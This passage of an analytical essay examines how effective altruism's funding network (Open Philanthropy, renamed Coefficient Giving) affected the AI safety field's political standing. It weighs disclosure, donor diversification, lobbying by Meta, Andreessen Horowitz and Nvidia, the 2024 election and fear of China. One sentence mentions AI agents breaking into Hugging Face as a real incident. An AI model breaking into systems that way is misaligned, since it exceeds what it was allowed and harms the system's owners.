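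But in the main announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) boasted that it had "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. That is roughly what its opponents accuse it of, so it would be a mistake to call the new name a disguise. The leadership had discussed the name in February 2025 and planned to keep the old one if nobody found a better one.

Opponents adjusted easily to the change. The table shows how four critical publications have described the grant-maker since then: Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an attack on grants for journalism; Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a summary of a report by a conservative group; InfluenceWatch, a conservative reference site on non-profits; and The Stanford Review, which investigated the employees' letter.

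| Publication | Old name given? | How it identified the grant-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Dossier | Yes, "recently rebranded" | The vehicle for Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, aligned with effective altruism |
| Bull Moose Project | Yes | Moskovitz's organisation, at the centre of a network of effective altruist donors |
| InfluenceWatch | Yes | A "left-of-center grantmaking coalition" |
| The Stanford Review | No | The organisation of "effective altruist Dustin Moskovitz" |

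The Stanford Review's attack did not depend on the old name because it targeted the donor directly. The name change also raised a new question for InfluenceWatch, which noted that the announcement did not mention Open Philanthropy Advisors, another non-profit that Tuna had formed at the end of 2024.

The forum's members mostly discussed whether the name was good. Several found it clunky and too mathematical, and one wondered whether anyone had tested it on the wealthy people it was meant to attract. Another thought that a grant-maker's name matters little once people know what it does. The critics' articles support his view, since the critics all knew what this grant-maker did.

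### Disclosure and its price

When the grant-maker changed its name, it also changed what it publishes. It turned its programmes into funds that outside donors can join. Each fund has a page that lists featured grants and the contributing donors who agree to be named. These pages replace the single database that covered every programme.

When Horizon, RAND, CSET or the Center for AI Safety acknowledged money from Open Philanthropy in 2023, a reader could be fairly sure that it came from Moskovitz and Tuna. A group that acknowledges Coefficient Giving today may be passing on money from someone who prefers to stay anonymous. David Skaggs, the ethics specialist, objected in 2023 that Horizon stood between its fellows and their real funder. The same objection could now apply to Coefficient Giving, which may stand between Horizon and an anonymous donor.

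The gap is small so far. Good Ventures has given a total of over $4 billion through Coefficient Giving, while other donors gave a little over $200 million in 2025. But the gap will grow if Coefficient Giving attracts new donors as planned. It could close the gap for its most sensitive work by accepting money for AI policy only from donors who agree to be named.

Disclosing funding also gives opponents material to use. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporting on AI and places fellows at newsrooms such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian. Articles it supports disclose its funding. Dossier used the centre's own figures to calculate an average grant of more than $7,600 per article, with some as high as $20,000, and traced much of the money to Coefficient Giving. It then complained that readers skip the disclosure at the end of the article, "and that is rather the point".

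Dossier treated the same disclosure both as proof of influence and as a way of hiding it. A grant of that size may well decide whether an article gets written, which is influence even if the donor never sees a draft. But people can have this argument only because the centre published its figures. Dossier's article also called Moskovitz a major shareholder in Anthropic, although he moved his stake to his charity in 2025.

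Encode had a similar experience when the Stanford Review linked it to effective altruism through the financial supporters that Encode itself lists. A group that doesn't publish its funders avoids this kind of article until a court case or a leaked document reveals them, as happened to the Center for AI Safety when the FTX estate went to court.

### New donors and possible allies

Finding other donors is the most practical answer to the charge that one billionaire pays for everything. Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice as much by November 2025. It had ten people working on partnerships and wanted to hear from anyone ready to give over $250,000 a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Coefficient Giving would advise large donors for free.

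Little of this appears to have gone to AI safety. The two big shared funds that Coefficient Giving described had $125 million from twelve partners to reduce lead poisoning and $120 million to speed up economic growth. AI safety groups still depend on the old source of funding. Redwood Research, for example, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

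Anthropic's founders and staff are likely to be the next large donors. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported in November 2026 that the company had pledged 5% of its shares to charity and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. If much of that reaches AI safety, the field will depend less on Moskovitz, but more of its money will come from people whose wealth depends on one AI company. Critics who question the field's independence would then have a stronger case than they had in 2023.

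New political allies have been harder to win than new donors. Bull Moose Project reported $611 million in political giving by effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, 99.8% of it to Democrats. The total is inflated because it includes wealthy Democrats such as Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, whom few people would call an effective altruist. But the same report put Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million, all to Democrats. A conservative group that joined an AI safety coalition would have to explain to its supporters why it was working with organisations that he funds.

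Some people in the field have tried to win over conservatives anyway. Bull Moose Project complained that the network was promoting versions of SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. If that is right, it is evidence of such an attempt, since all five states had Republican governors and no such bill could pass there without Republican votes.

The clearest refusal came from the left. Émile Torres, who wrote with Timnit Gebru about TESCREAL, an acronym for the ideologies behind artificial general intelligence, also wants to stop what Torres calls an "out-of-control AI race". But in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), published days after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections, Torres described plans for a rival institute that would oppose those ideologies and advise young progressives entering Congress.

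Torres's position is internally consistent. Someone who thinks these ideologies caused the race will not join their followers in trying to end it, however much the two sides agree about the danger. AI safety loses an ally as a result, but this may not hurt the effort to end the race much. A member of Congress cannot easily dismiss warnings about AI as effective altruist propaganda when they come from an institute founded to oppose the movement.

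### Explaining the movement

By November 2026 the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult". That month Zachary Robinson told AFP that the scrutiny since the summer was an opportunity for the movement to open up instead of retreating, because "people are curious to learn about us now" (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He thought the movement's ideas were strange enough that people could honestly misunderstand them, and that its members could explain them better.

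Robinson also said that it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. AI gets the most emphasis at present, he said, but global health and development has received much more money for many years. If people believed this, a malaria charity would have less to fear from a row about AI, and an AI researcher could more easily accept a grant without seeming to join a sect.

He had some encouraging signs, including attendance at the movement's New York conference in October. "We're on an up right now," he said. But attendance by people who already like the movement is weak evidence about everyone else. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the conference, was a more useful example because he had at first found the focus on AI "a little bit off-putting" and now thought he had been wrong.

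The movement has no leader, which makes openness harder. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thought the lack of a leader was good but admitted that "sometimes the story doesn't get told." Nobody has the authority to apologise for effective altruism or correct false claims on its behalf. Robinson's organisation supports the movement but doesn't direct it. A policy of openness would also have to cover his seat among Anthropic's trustees in 2025, which would interest a hostile reader more than anything else about him.

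Members had discussed the problem since Politico's first investigation in 2023. Several complained on the forum that a few minutes of searching would have shown the reporter how much they had written about whether the risk is real. One person replied that these thousands of posts were written for people who had already accepted the arguments of Nick Bostrom and others, in jargon that outsiders can't follow. The criticism was fair, and journalists could not have written the missing explanation for them. Another member thought the investigation was right to raise Open Philanthropy's investments, board seats and family connections.

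Openness also gives the people who practise it less privacy. During the argument about Anthropic in 2025, a forum member quoted Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page, which said that both were "excited about effective altruism". Some readers thought this was unfair. Others replied that an executive of a leading AI company has to expect people to check her public statements against her earlier ones. One member said that several people he had tried to hire for senior jobs in the movement had refused because they did not want the forum to discuss their private lives.

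### Whether AI safety should separate from effective altruism

The argument over Anthropic grew into a larger one about whether people who work on AI safety should keep their ties to effective altruism. The simplest reason to cut them is that nobody can control what other members of the movement do. The person who compared Anthropic's founders to former Catholics thought it bad for the movement if everyone who deals with it "has to worry about being liable for life" for its future conduct. FTX had shown that this liability could be large and could fall on people who had never met Sam Bankman-Fried.

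Officials can also infer less from a person's connection to effective altruism than they might think. One commenter noted that some of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from within the movement, so two witnesses labeled effective altruists might give a Senate committee opposite advice about the company.

Members objected that each person who drops the label makes it worse for those who keep it. Someone who leaves quietly protects his own reputation, but the public then sees fewer of the movement's respectable members and associates it more with Bankman-Fried and other notorious ones. That gives the next person a stronger reason to leave. Economists would call this a commons problem, in which individuals gain by using something that all of them need but nobody has enough reason to maintain. Rethink Priorities' survey found that many members had already dropped the name by early 2024.

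Effective altruism's careers service, 80,000 Hours, and its conferences and student groups have sent people into AI safety jobs for a decade, and Anthropic has hired many of them. One commenter guessed that the Anthropic executives who played down their connection to the movement would be sorry if 80,000 Hours started telling people not to work at the company. Another thought the exchange was fair, because Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research and its early investors from the movement had made a great deal of money.

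Members also argued about concealment. One commenter wrote that "the best optics are honesty, earnestness, and candor." He claimed that nobody cared about effective altruism except its members and a few critics acting in bad faith, and that evasive answers made those critics look right. Another member objected that many people in the technology industry did care, because they wrongly believed the movement had organised Altman's dismissal. The first commenter conceded that he had exaggerated and guessed that perhaps 20% of people in the industry had heard of effective altruism, but he still believed few of them thought about it much.

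Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 tested both views. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards artificial general intelligence, said he had more or less accepted the story of an engineer alarmed by his own work, then learned that Coxon had belonged to the movement's circle before joining OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026), he called the resignation part of a well-organised media campaign, though he granted that Coxon's fears seemed "heartfelt".

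Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest, which is stronger evidence that he was sincere than his earlier friendships are that he was not. If he had described his history when he resigned, Goertzel would have had less to reveal. Goertzel might still have written the article, because being open about ties to the movement answers the charge of concealment but not objections to the movement itself. Paul Christiano's ties were public knowledge, and critics attacked him for them anyway.

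Money is the hardest part of the argument over ties to effective altruism, because it is a reason both to cut them and to keep them. One forum member estimated in 2025 that people sympathetic to the movement held Anthropic shares worth from $5 billion to more than $30 billion. He thought what they did with this wealth mattered far more than how the company talked about effective altruism. Cutting ties with the donors would mean giving up much of the money that AI safety groups can expect.

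Another member replied that such wealth creates a conflict of interest for the whole movement. Groups that hope for grants might go easy on Anthropic, be harsher with OpenAI, or shape policy proposals to suit Anthropic, even if no donor asked them to. He would not trust effective altruists' opinions of cryptocurrency or of Asana, Moskovitz's software company, for the same reason, but the movement doesn't work on those subjects, so the harm there is slight. He argued that officials would be entitled to assume the movement was biased on AI until it proved otherwise, which is very hard to do in a technical field that changes so quickly.

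A similar worry, about influence instead of money, had come up in 2023. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, claimed that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies. If she was right, the ties to companies constrained the field more than the effective altruist label did, and dropping the label would not have removed that constraint.

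The member who raised the conflict of interest suggested a firewall between donors who hold Anthropic shares and the staff who choose grants. This would stop donors from giving instructions, but grantees would still know where the money came from. Selling the shares would reduce the conflict more, because donors who have sold no longer gain when Anthropic does well. Selling was difficult until November 2026 because the company was private. Its founders can now sell on a public market, and the sooner they fund their charities with cash instead of shares, the weaker the objection to their money becomes.

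## What else explains the setbacks, and would a different network have been spared?

Between April 2024 and June 2025 the AI safety field lost much of the influence it had gained in American government. Senior members of Congress turned away from licensing, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. Damage to the field's reputation from the earlier FTX collapse and OpenAI crisis may have contributed, but so may other factors. The number of lobbyists working on AI had more than doubled, the presidency had changed hands, the evidence for an AI catastrophe was thin, and many politicians feared that China would overtake the United States.

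If reputation had been the main cause, we would expect proposals linked to effective altruism to have failed while similar proposals from other people passed. The other explanations imply a different pattern.

| Main cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | Bills that large companies disliked fail whoever proposes them, and the companies that spend most win most |
| The November 2024 election | Losses begin in January 2025, hit all of Biden's AI policy, and stop at the American border |
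| Doubts about the evidence | Sceptics say what evidence they lack, support research to find it, and change their minds when it arrives |
| Fear of China | Limits on American developers fail, but limits on sales to China survive |

### The lobbying campaign of 2024

IBM and Meta led the alliance that, according to Politico, made Congress more sceptical of AI risk. It also included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Lobbyists often presented their work as teaching. According to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press article from before the 2024 election, they brought lawmakers slides and briefing papers and explained how the technology worked. Most wanted to convince Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that the United States need not copy the European Union's AI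 Act. Craig Albright, the top lobbyist of a trade group whose members included Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, said they were "pushing on an open door".

Companies report one lobbying total for all subjects, so nobody knows how much they spent on AI alone (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*). The totals below come from Axios (2025) for Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, Axios (2024) for IBM, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) for Nvidia. The last row shows figures for one of the field's own lobbying groups from Legis1, a lobbying-data site.

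| Organisation | Federal lobbying on all subjects |
|---|---|
| Meta | $24.2 million in 2024, up from $19.3 million in 2023 |
| IBM | $2 million in the second quarter of 2024 and $940,000 in the third |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.7 million in 2024, up from $950,000 |
| OpenAI | $1.7 million in 2024, up from $260,000 |
| Nvidia | $640,000 in 2024 |
| Center for AI Policy | About $406,000 from December 2023 to the end of 2024 |

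Meta's total covers children's safety, privacy and much else, so it greatly overstates what the company spent on AI. Andreessen Horowitz, a fairer comparison, spent about four times as much as the Center for AI Policy. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm had an income of only $718,870 in 2023, according to Cause IQ.

But the field as a whole had money. Open Philanthropy gave RAND about $26 million in 2023, more than Meta spent on lobbying in either that year or 2024, though the grants were for research and RAND could spread them over several years. American law also limits how much charities may lobby. Still, the field had put far more money into research and fellowships than into people who could argue with legislators about a particular bill.

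The best evidence that lobbying mattered comes from a bill unrelated to effective altruism. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made social media companies do more to protect children, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 and then died in the House. Minkin (2025), in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration After Spending Record Sums*, quoted a colleague at the campaign group Issue One who said the reason was "simple: money". The colleague had campaigned for the bill, so his certainty deserves some caution, but the bill's failure is what one would expect if companies could block a law regardless of its supporters' reputation.

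Lobbyists also had the advantage of defending the status quo, since blocking a law is much easier than passing one. Congress rarely regulates technology, so opponents of licensing only had to prevent agreement until lawmakers moved on. The Associated Press reported that both lawmakers and lobbyists attributed the lack of legislation to the lobbying campaign. The lawmakers' account is probably more credible, because they have less reason than lobbyists to say the campaign worked.

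The timing is less clear. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, counted 1,332 federal lobbyists who reported work on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2022, 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024. The largest proportional rise came in 2023, when Congress was most receptive to warnings about extinction, though lobbyists may have needed some months to have an effect. The count also includes people working for hospitals and retailers, who may have had no view on frontier AI. Tanglis and O'Grady work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules.

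Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to who won. In July 2025 Axios noted that Nvidia was winning major concessions in Washington while spending less than other large technology companies. That month Trump relaxed the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, and he lifted it in December. Nvidia increased its lobbying budget to $4.9 million in 2025, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also met Trump several times. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by a group very critical of the administration, quoted Huang as saying that officials were always available when he called. A company with that kind of access has less need for lobbyists, and the access doesn't appear in lobbying disclosures.

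After 2024 companies shifted from persuading lawmakers to trying to influence who got elected. By February 2026 Leading the Future, a political committee that backs candidates friendly to the AI industry, had $125 million, according to Sludge (2026). The Revolving Door Project later put Andreessen Horowitz's gifts to it at $50 million and Marc Andreessen's own at $25 million. The committee's affiliates had already spent more than $5.1 million on congressional races, partly against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Most of their advertisements did not mention AI, which suggests the committee did not expect arguments about AI, let alone effective altruism, to win votes.

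Anthropic is funding a rival committee with $20 million. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, against OpenAI's $1.02 million. The company closest to the AI safety field can now pay for the kind of access that the field's charities lacked in 2024.

### The November 2024 election

The election explains the losses of early 2025 well. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended both the reporting rule that RAND had helped to draft and the sections on discrimination, privacy and workers, which effective altruists had little to do with. Republicans had promised the repeal on free speech grounds. The British institute, under a different government, continued to grow.

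The November election cannot explain the setbacks that came before it. Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the vote, and Jay Obernolte had rejected licensing in April. Some officials may have anticipated a Republican victory, but Newsom had no obvious reason to adjust California's law to suit Trump.

The election is also hard to separate from the industry's influence, because technology investors and companies helped fund Trump's campaign and inauguration. Andreessen gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2024, and the investor David Sacks raised $12 million for Trump at a dinner in his San Francisco home. After the election, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to the inauguration.

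Elon Musk's donations don't fit well with the idea that donors bought Trump's AI policy. He gave more than $250 million to groups supporting Trump, far more than Andreessen or Sacks. He had also paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first AI grants and had supported SB 1047. If donations alone had decided AI policy, the safety field might have expected to gain something from his. Trump instead adopted a position close to Andreessen's, probably because it matched what most Republicans already thought about regulation.

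### Doubts about the evidence

Several politicians acted as honest sceptics would. Ted Lieu asked for a specific threat and took up regulation again once he had one. Members of the House science committee complained that AI safety groups did not support their claims, then asked for more money for the institute that would test those claims. They would have had little reason to fund this research if they had simply written off the field. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted model releases and later signed one that requires companies to report incidents.

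But a politician who mentioned weak evidence may have been repeating a lobbyist. The industry's main aim was to persuade Congress that the fears were overblown, and most members cannot check a technical claim themselves. Academics told the Associated Press that members listened more readily to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. Max Tegmark compared the academics' position to explaining something in the front row of a heavy metal concert. The article called him an MIT professor without mentioning that he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so readers could not tell that he was campaigning too.

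Reputation could have mattered here without anyone saying so. People who cannot judge an argument often judge the person making it, and by 2024 a congressional aide could easily learn that many of those warning about extinction belonged to the same movement as Sam Bankman-Fried. Without private records, nobody can measure how often reputation had this effect. But a respected body with no such ties would also have struggled to supply what Lieu wanted, because until AI agents broke into Hugging Face there was no incident like that to show him.

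### Fear of falling behind China

Until the end of 2024, policy was roughly what one would expect if fear of China had been driving it. Licensing failed, while Biden's controls on chip exports, which former CSET staff had helped to design, stayed in force. The same fear therefore hurt one of the AI safety field's proposals and helped another. That fear was also older than the dispute over effective altruism. Winters described how a national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt until 2021, urged the government to spend more to compete with China and boasted on Twitter of inspiring hundreds of bills.

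The pattern broke down in 2025, when the administration refused new rules for American developers and also allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced chips to China. Both decisions favored American companies. Defenders of the sales can argue that it is better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips, but a government that feared China enough to reject safety rules would normally hesitate to sell it the hardware.

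Industry lobbyists sometimes used the EU, rather than China, as their main example. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who works on AI, said that the lobbyists' "constant theme is don't do what the EU has done."

### Other networks with people in government

People had complained about outsiders paying government staff before effective altruism's critics did. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who criticised Open Philanthropy's network in 2023, said it was following "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt's. Schmidt is not part of effective altruism, so his case helps to show which criticisms any such network would attract.

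Eric Schmidt's philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, could not legally lend staff to federal agencies directly because it was not a non-profit, so it gave money to the Federation of American Scientists, which placed fellows in them. In March 2022 Politico revealed that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid two employees of the White House science office, including Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff. The office's former general counsel later filed a whistleblower complaint about conflicts of interest.

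That December, *Working the Refs*, by the watchdog Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 24 fellows in government posts. The total has the same weakness as some of the claims about Horizon. It includes everyone the federation's programme had placed, although Schmidt Futures said it was one of 20 contributors and only two of the fellows called themselves Schmidt fellows. There is better evidence of concealment, since a fellow who also worked at Schmidt Futures was on the federation's public list on 23 March 2022 and was gone by 29 March, the day after Politico's story.

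The Republican senator Chuck Grassley (2023) then wrote to the White House science office on 10 January, giving it two weeks to provide the names and duties of all its borrowed staff, the agreements behind their assignments, and its communications with Schmidt's organisations. Like Ted Cruz, who made a similar request eighteen months later, Grassley belonged to the Senate minority and could not force an answer.

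Schmidt's network lost little. The science office's lawyers urged one employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt funded. A court had earlier ordered his AI commission to open its meetings and records, after a lawsuit by the privacy group where Winters worked. But when the commission closed, its director and at least 13 other staff members moved to a new private organization that Schmidt had set up. The director also gained a seat on the government's AI advisory committee.

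Schmidt had a more direct financial conflict than Dustin Moskovitz did. He was an early investor in Rebellion Defense, which makes AI for the military and had won government contracts. His network faced scrutiny from reporters, watchdogs, a whistleblower and a senator, as Open Philanthropy's did. But few people mocked what his fellows believed, and years later nobody treated an association with him as a reason to reject an expert.

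TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices, is a weaker comparison. Spokesmen for Horizon and Open Philanthropy cited it in 2023 as a similar fellowship, and Politico did not accuse it of anything. It may have avoided criticism because it promoted no particular view of AI, or because no reporter had looked at it closely. POGO objected that Horizon's fellows worked on issues in which their funder had a policy interest, which would apply to TechCongress only if its donors had such interests too.

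The technology investors around Trump have more power than any of these fellows had. Sacks was the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. His financial disclosure listed 708 investments in technology companies, 449 of them in AI. He said he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency. After leaving that post, he became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Twelve of its 13 members are technology executives or investors, including Andreessen and Huang.

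Andreessen Horowitz has less formal power but is regularly the first outsider senior White House officials call before making decisions that affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The firm and its founders have given $12 million to Trump's political committee, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Neither Sacks nor the firm appears to have lost access because of the extensive critical coverage they have received.

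In these cases, losses were tied more closely to who held office than to how serious the conflict of interest was. Schmidt's allies held office when Grassley wrote, and Open Philanthropy's grantees kept most of their access while Biden was president. The investors' allies hold office now. A committee chairman from the other party could cause trouble for the investors, as Cruz did for his targets after January 2025. Three networks and a fellowship are too few to prove a general rule.

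### One donor or many

Critics of the AI safety field often treated reliance on Open Philanthropy as the root of the problem. If they were right, the organisations that relied most on Open Philanthropy should have suffered the worst attacks. CSET and RAND are a useful test because they did similar work but differed enormously in how much they depended on it.

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET totaled $101.9 million. The calculation includes only one other source of CSET funding, $2 million from the Hewlett Foundation. RAND takes in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, mostly from government contracts, and the table uses an assumed figure of $350 million for 2023.

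| Organisation | From Open Philanthropy | Total income | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, founding grants onwards | $101.9 million | $103.9 million | 98% |
| RAND, 2023 | $26 million | $350 million (assumed) | 7% |

The RAND figure does not need to be exact, because the share would still have been below 15% if RAND's income had been half as large. Yet RAND faced more damaging accusations than CSET. Politico devoted much of its second investigation to RAND, Cruz demanded documents from it, and two anonymous sources named it among the grantees that worried the House science committee. Articles mostly mentioned CSET as an example of what Open Philanthropy had funded.

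A critic could fairly answer that RAND's total income is the wrong denominator, because money for military logistics does nothing to make an AI researcher independent. Open Philanthropy's gifts of April and October 2023 totaled $16 million and went mostly to RAND's work on AI and technology policy. If that work cost $20 million that year, the gifts equaled 80% of its cost. A team inside a large institution can therefore depend on one donor almost as heavily as CSET did, which would explain why RAND's staff were worried.

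Adding donors does not necessarily help either. In 2022 the Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy and at least $6.5 million from FTX, and the FTX money led to a subpoena. Having two donors from the same social circle gave the center more money but also a second source of possible embarrassment. Diversifying would have protected it only if the new donors had moved in different circles and had different reasons for giving.

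Reliance on a single donor does not explain who came under attack, though it made the accusation easy to state and would have been dangerous if Moskovitz had changed his mind about AI.

### Belief, secrecy, family ties and success

Shared belief did more to make the criticism last. Deborah Raji, a critic of Open Philanthropy's network, said its members were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore much better coordinated than their opponents. People can stop taking Schmidt's money, but they keep their beliefs when they change jobs, so critics could attack Paul Christiano's appointment without showing that any donor influenced him. The network's belief is also unusual enough to mock. Andreessen's circle has strong beliefs too, set out in a manifesto, but these have not harmed it in Washington, where the president largely agrees with them. Odd beliefs seem to hurt a network mainly when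 the people in power do not share them.

Reporters got their best material about both Schmidt's fellows and Open Philanthropy's from undisclosed ties. The missing name on the federation's website resembles Jeff Alstott's request to keep his licensing plan off the internet. In each case an ordinary activity looked worse because somebody had tried to keep it quiet. Secrecy was also the easiest weakness to avoid. Disclosure would not have prevented criticism, as Sacks's list of investments shows, but it would have kept critics from alleging concealment.

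Family links to AI companies were rarer and harder to fix. Holden Karnofsky could disclose his marriage to Anthropic's president, but disclosure would not remove the conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy could have kept him out of decisions that affected the company, and said so publicly. Such ties do not by themselves prevent influence. Donald Trump Jr. helps to run a firm that has invested in Anduril, which sells military drones to his father's government and had 35 lobbyists working on AI in 2025. Critics could use Open Philanthropy's family ties against it because it claimed to act for humanity in general, which made a private interest look worse.

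The networks that reporters investigated had all succeeded in gaining influence. Reporters looked into Schmidt's network when it reached the White House science office, Horizon when its fellows were working for senators Chuck Schumer had chosen, and Andreessen Horowitz when officials began calling it first. An unknown network with the same donors and beliefs would probably have escaped attention, but only because it had no influence worth investigating. Supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy agreed that its network had grown because Congress lacked technical staff. Any network that filled that gap would have faced questions about its funding.

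Other organisations tried to influence the same debate without these liabilities. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives briefed congressional staff and Senator Cory Booker on the harm that AI was doing to civil rights. They had no links to FTX or the OpenAI board, and their good name spared them personal attacks such as the accusation of belonging to a cult. But Congress did not pass the general protections they wanted either, and Trump revoked Biden's instructions on discrimination together with the reporting rule. The comparison is imperfect, because their network was smaller and many conservatives disliked anti-discrimination rules for separate reasons.
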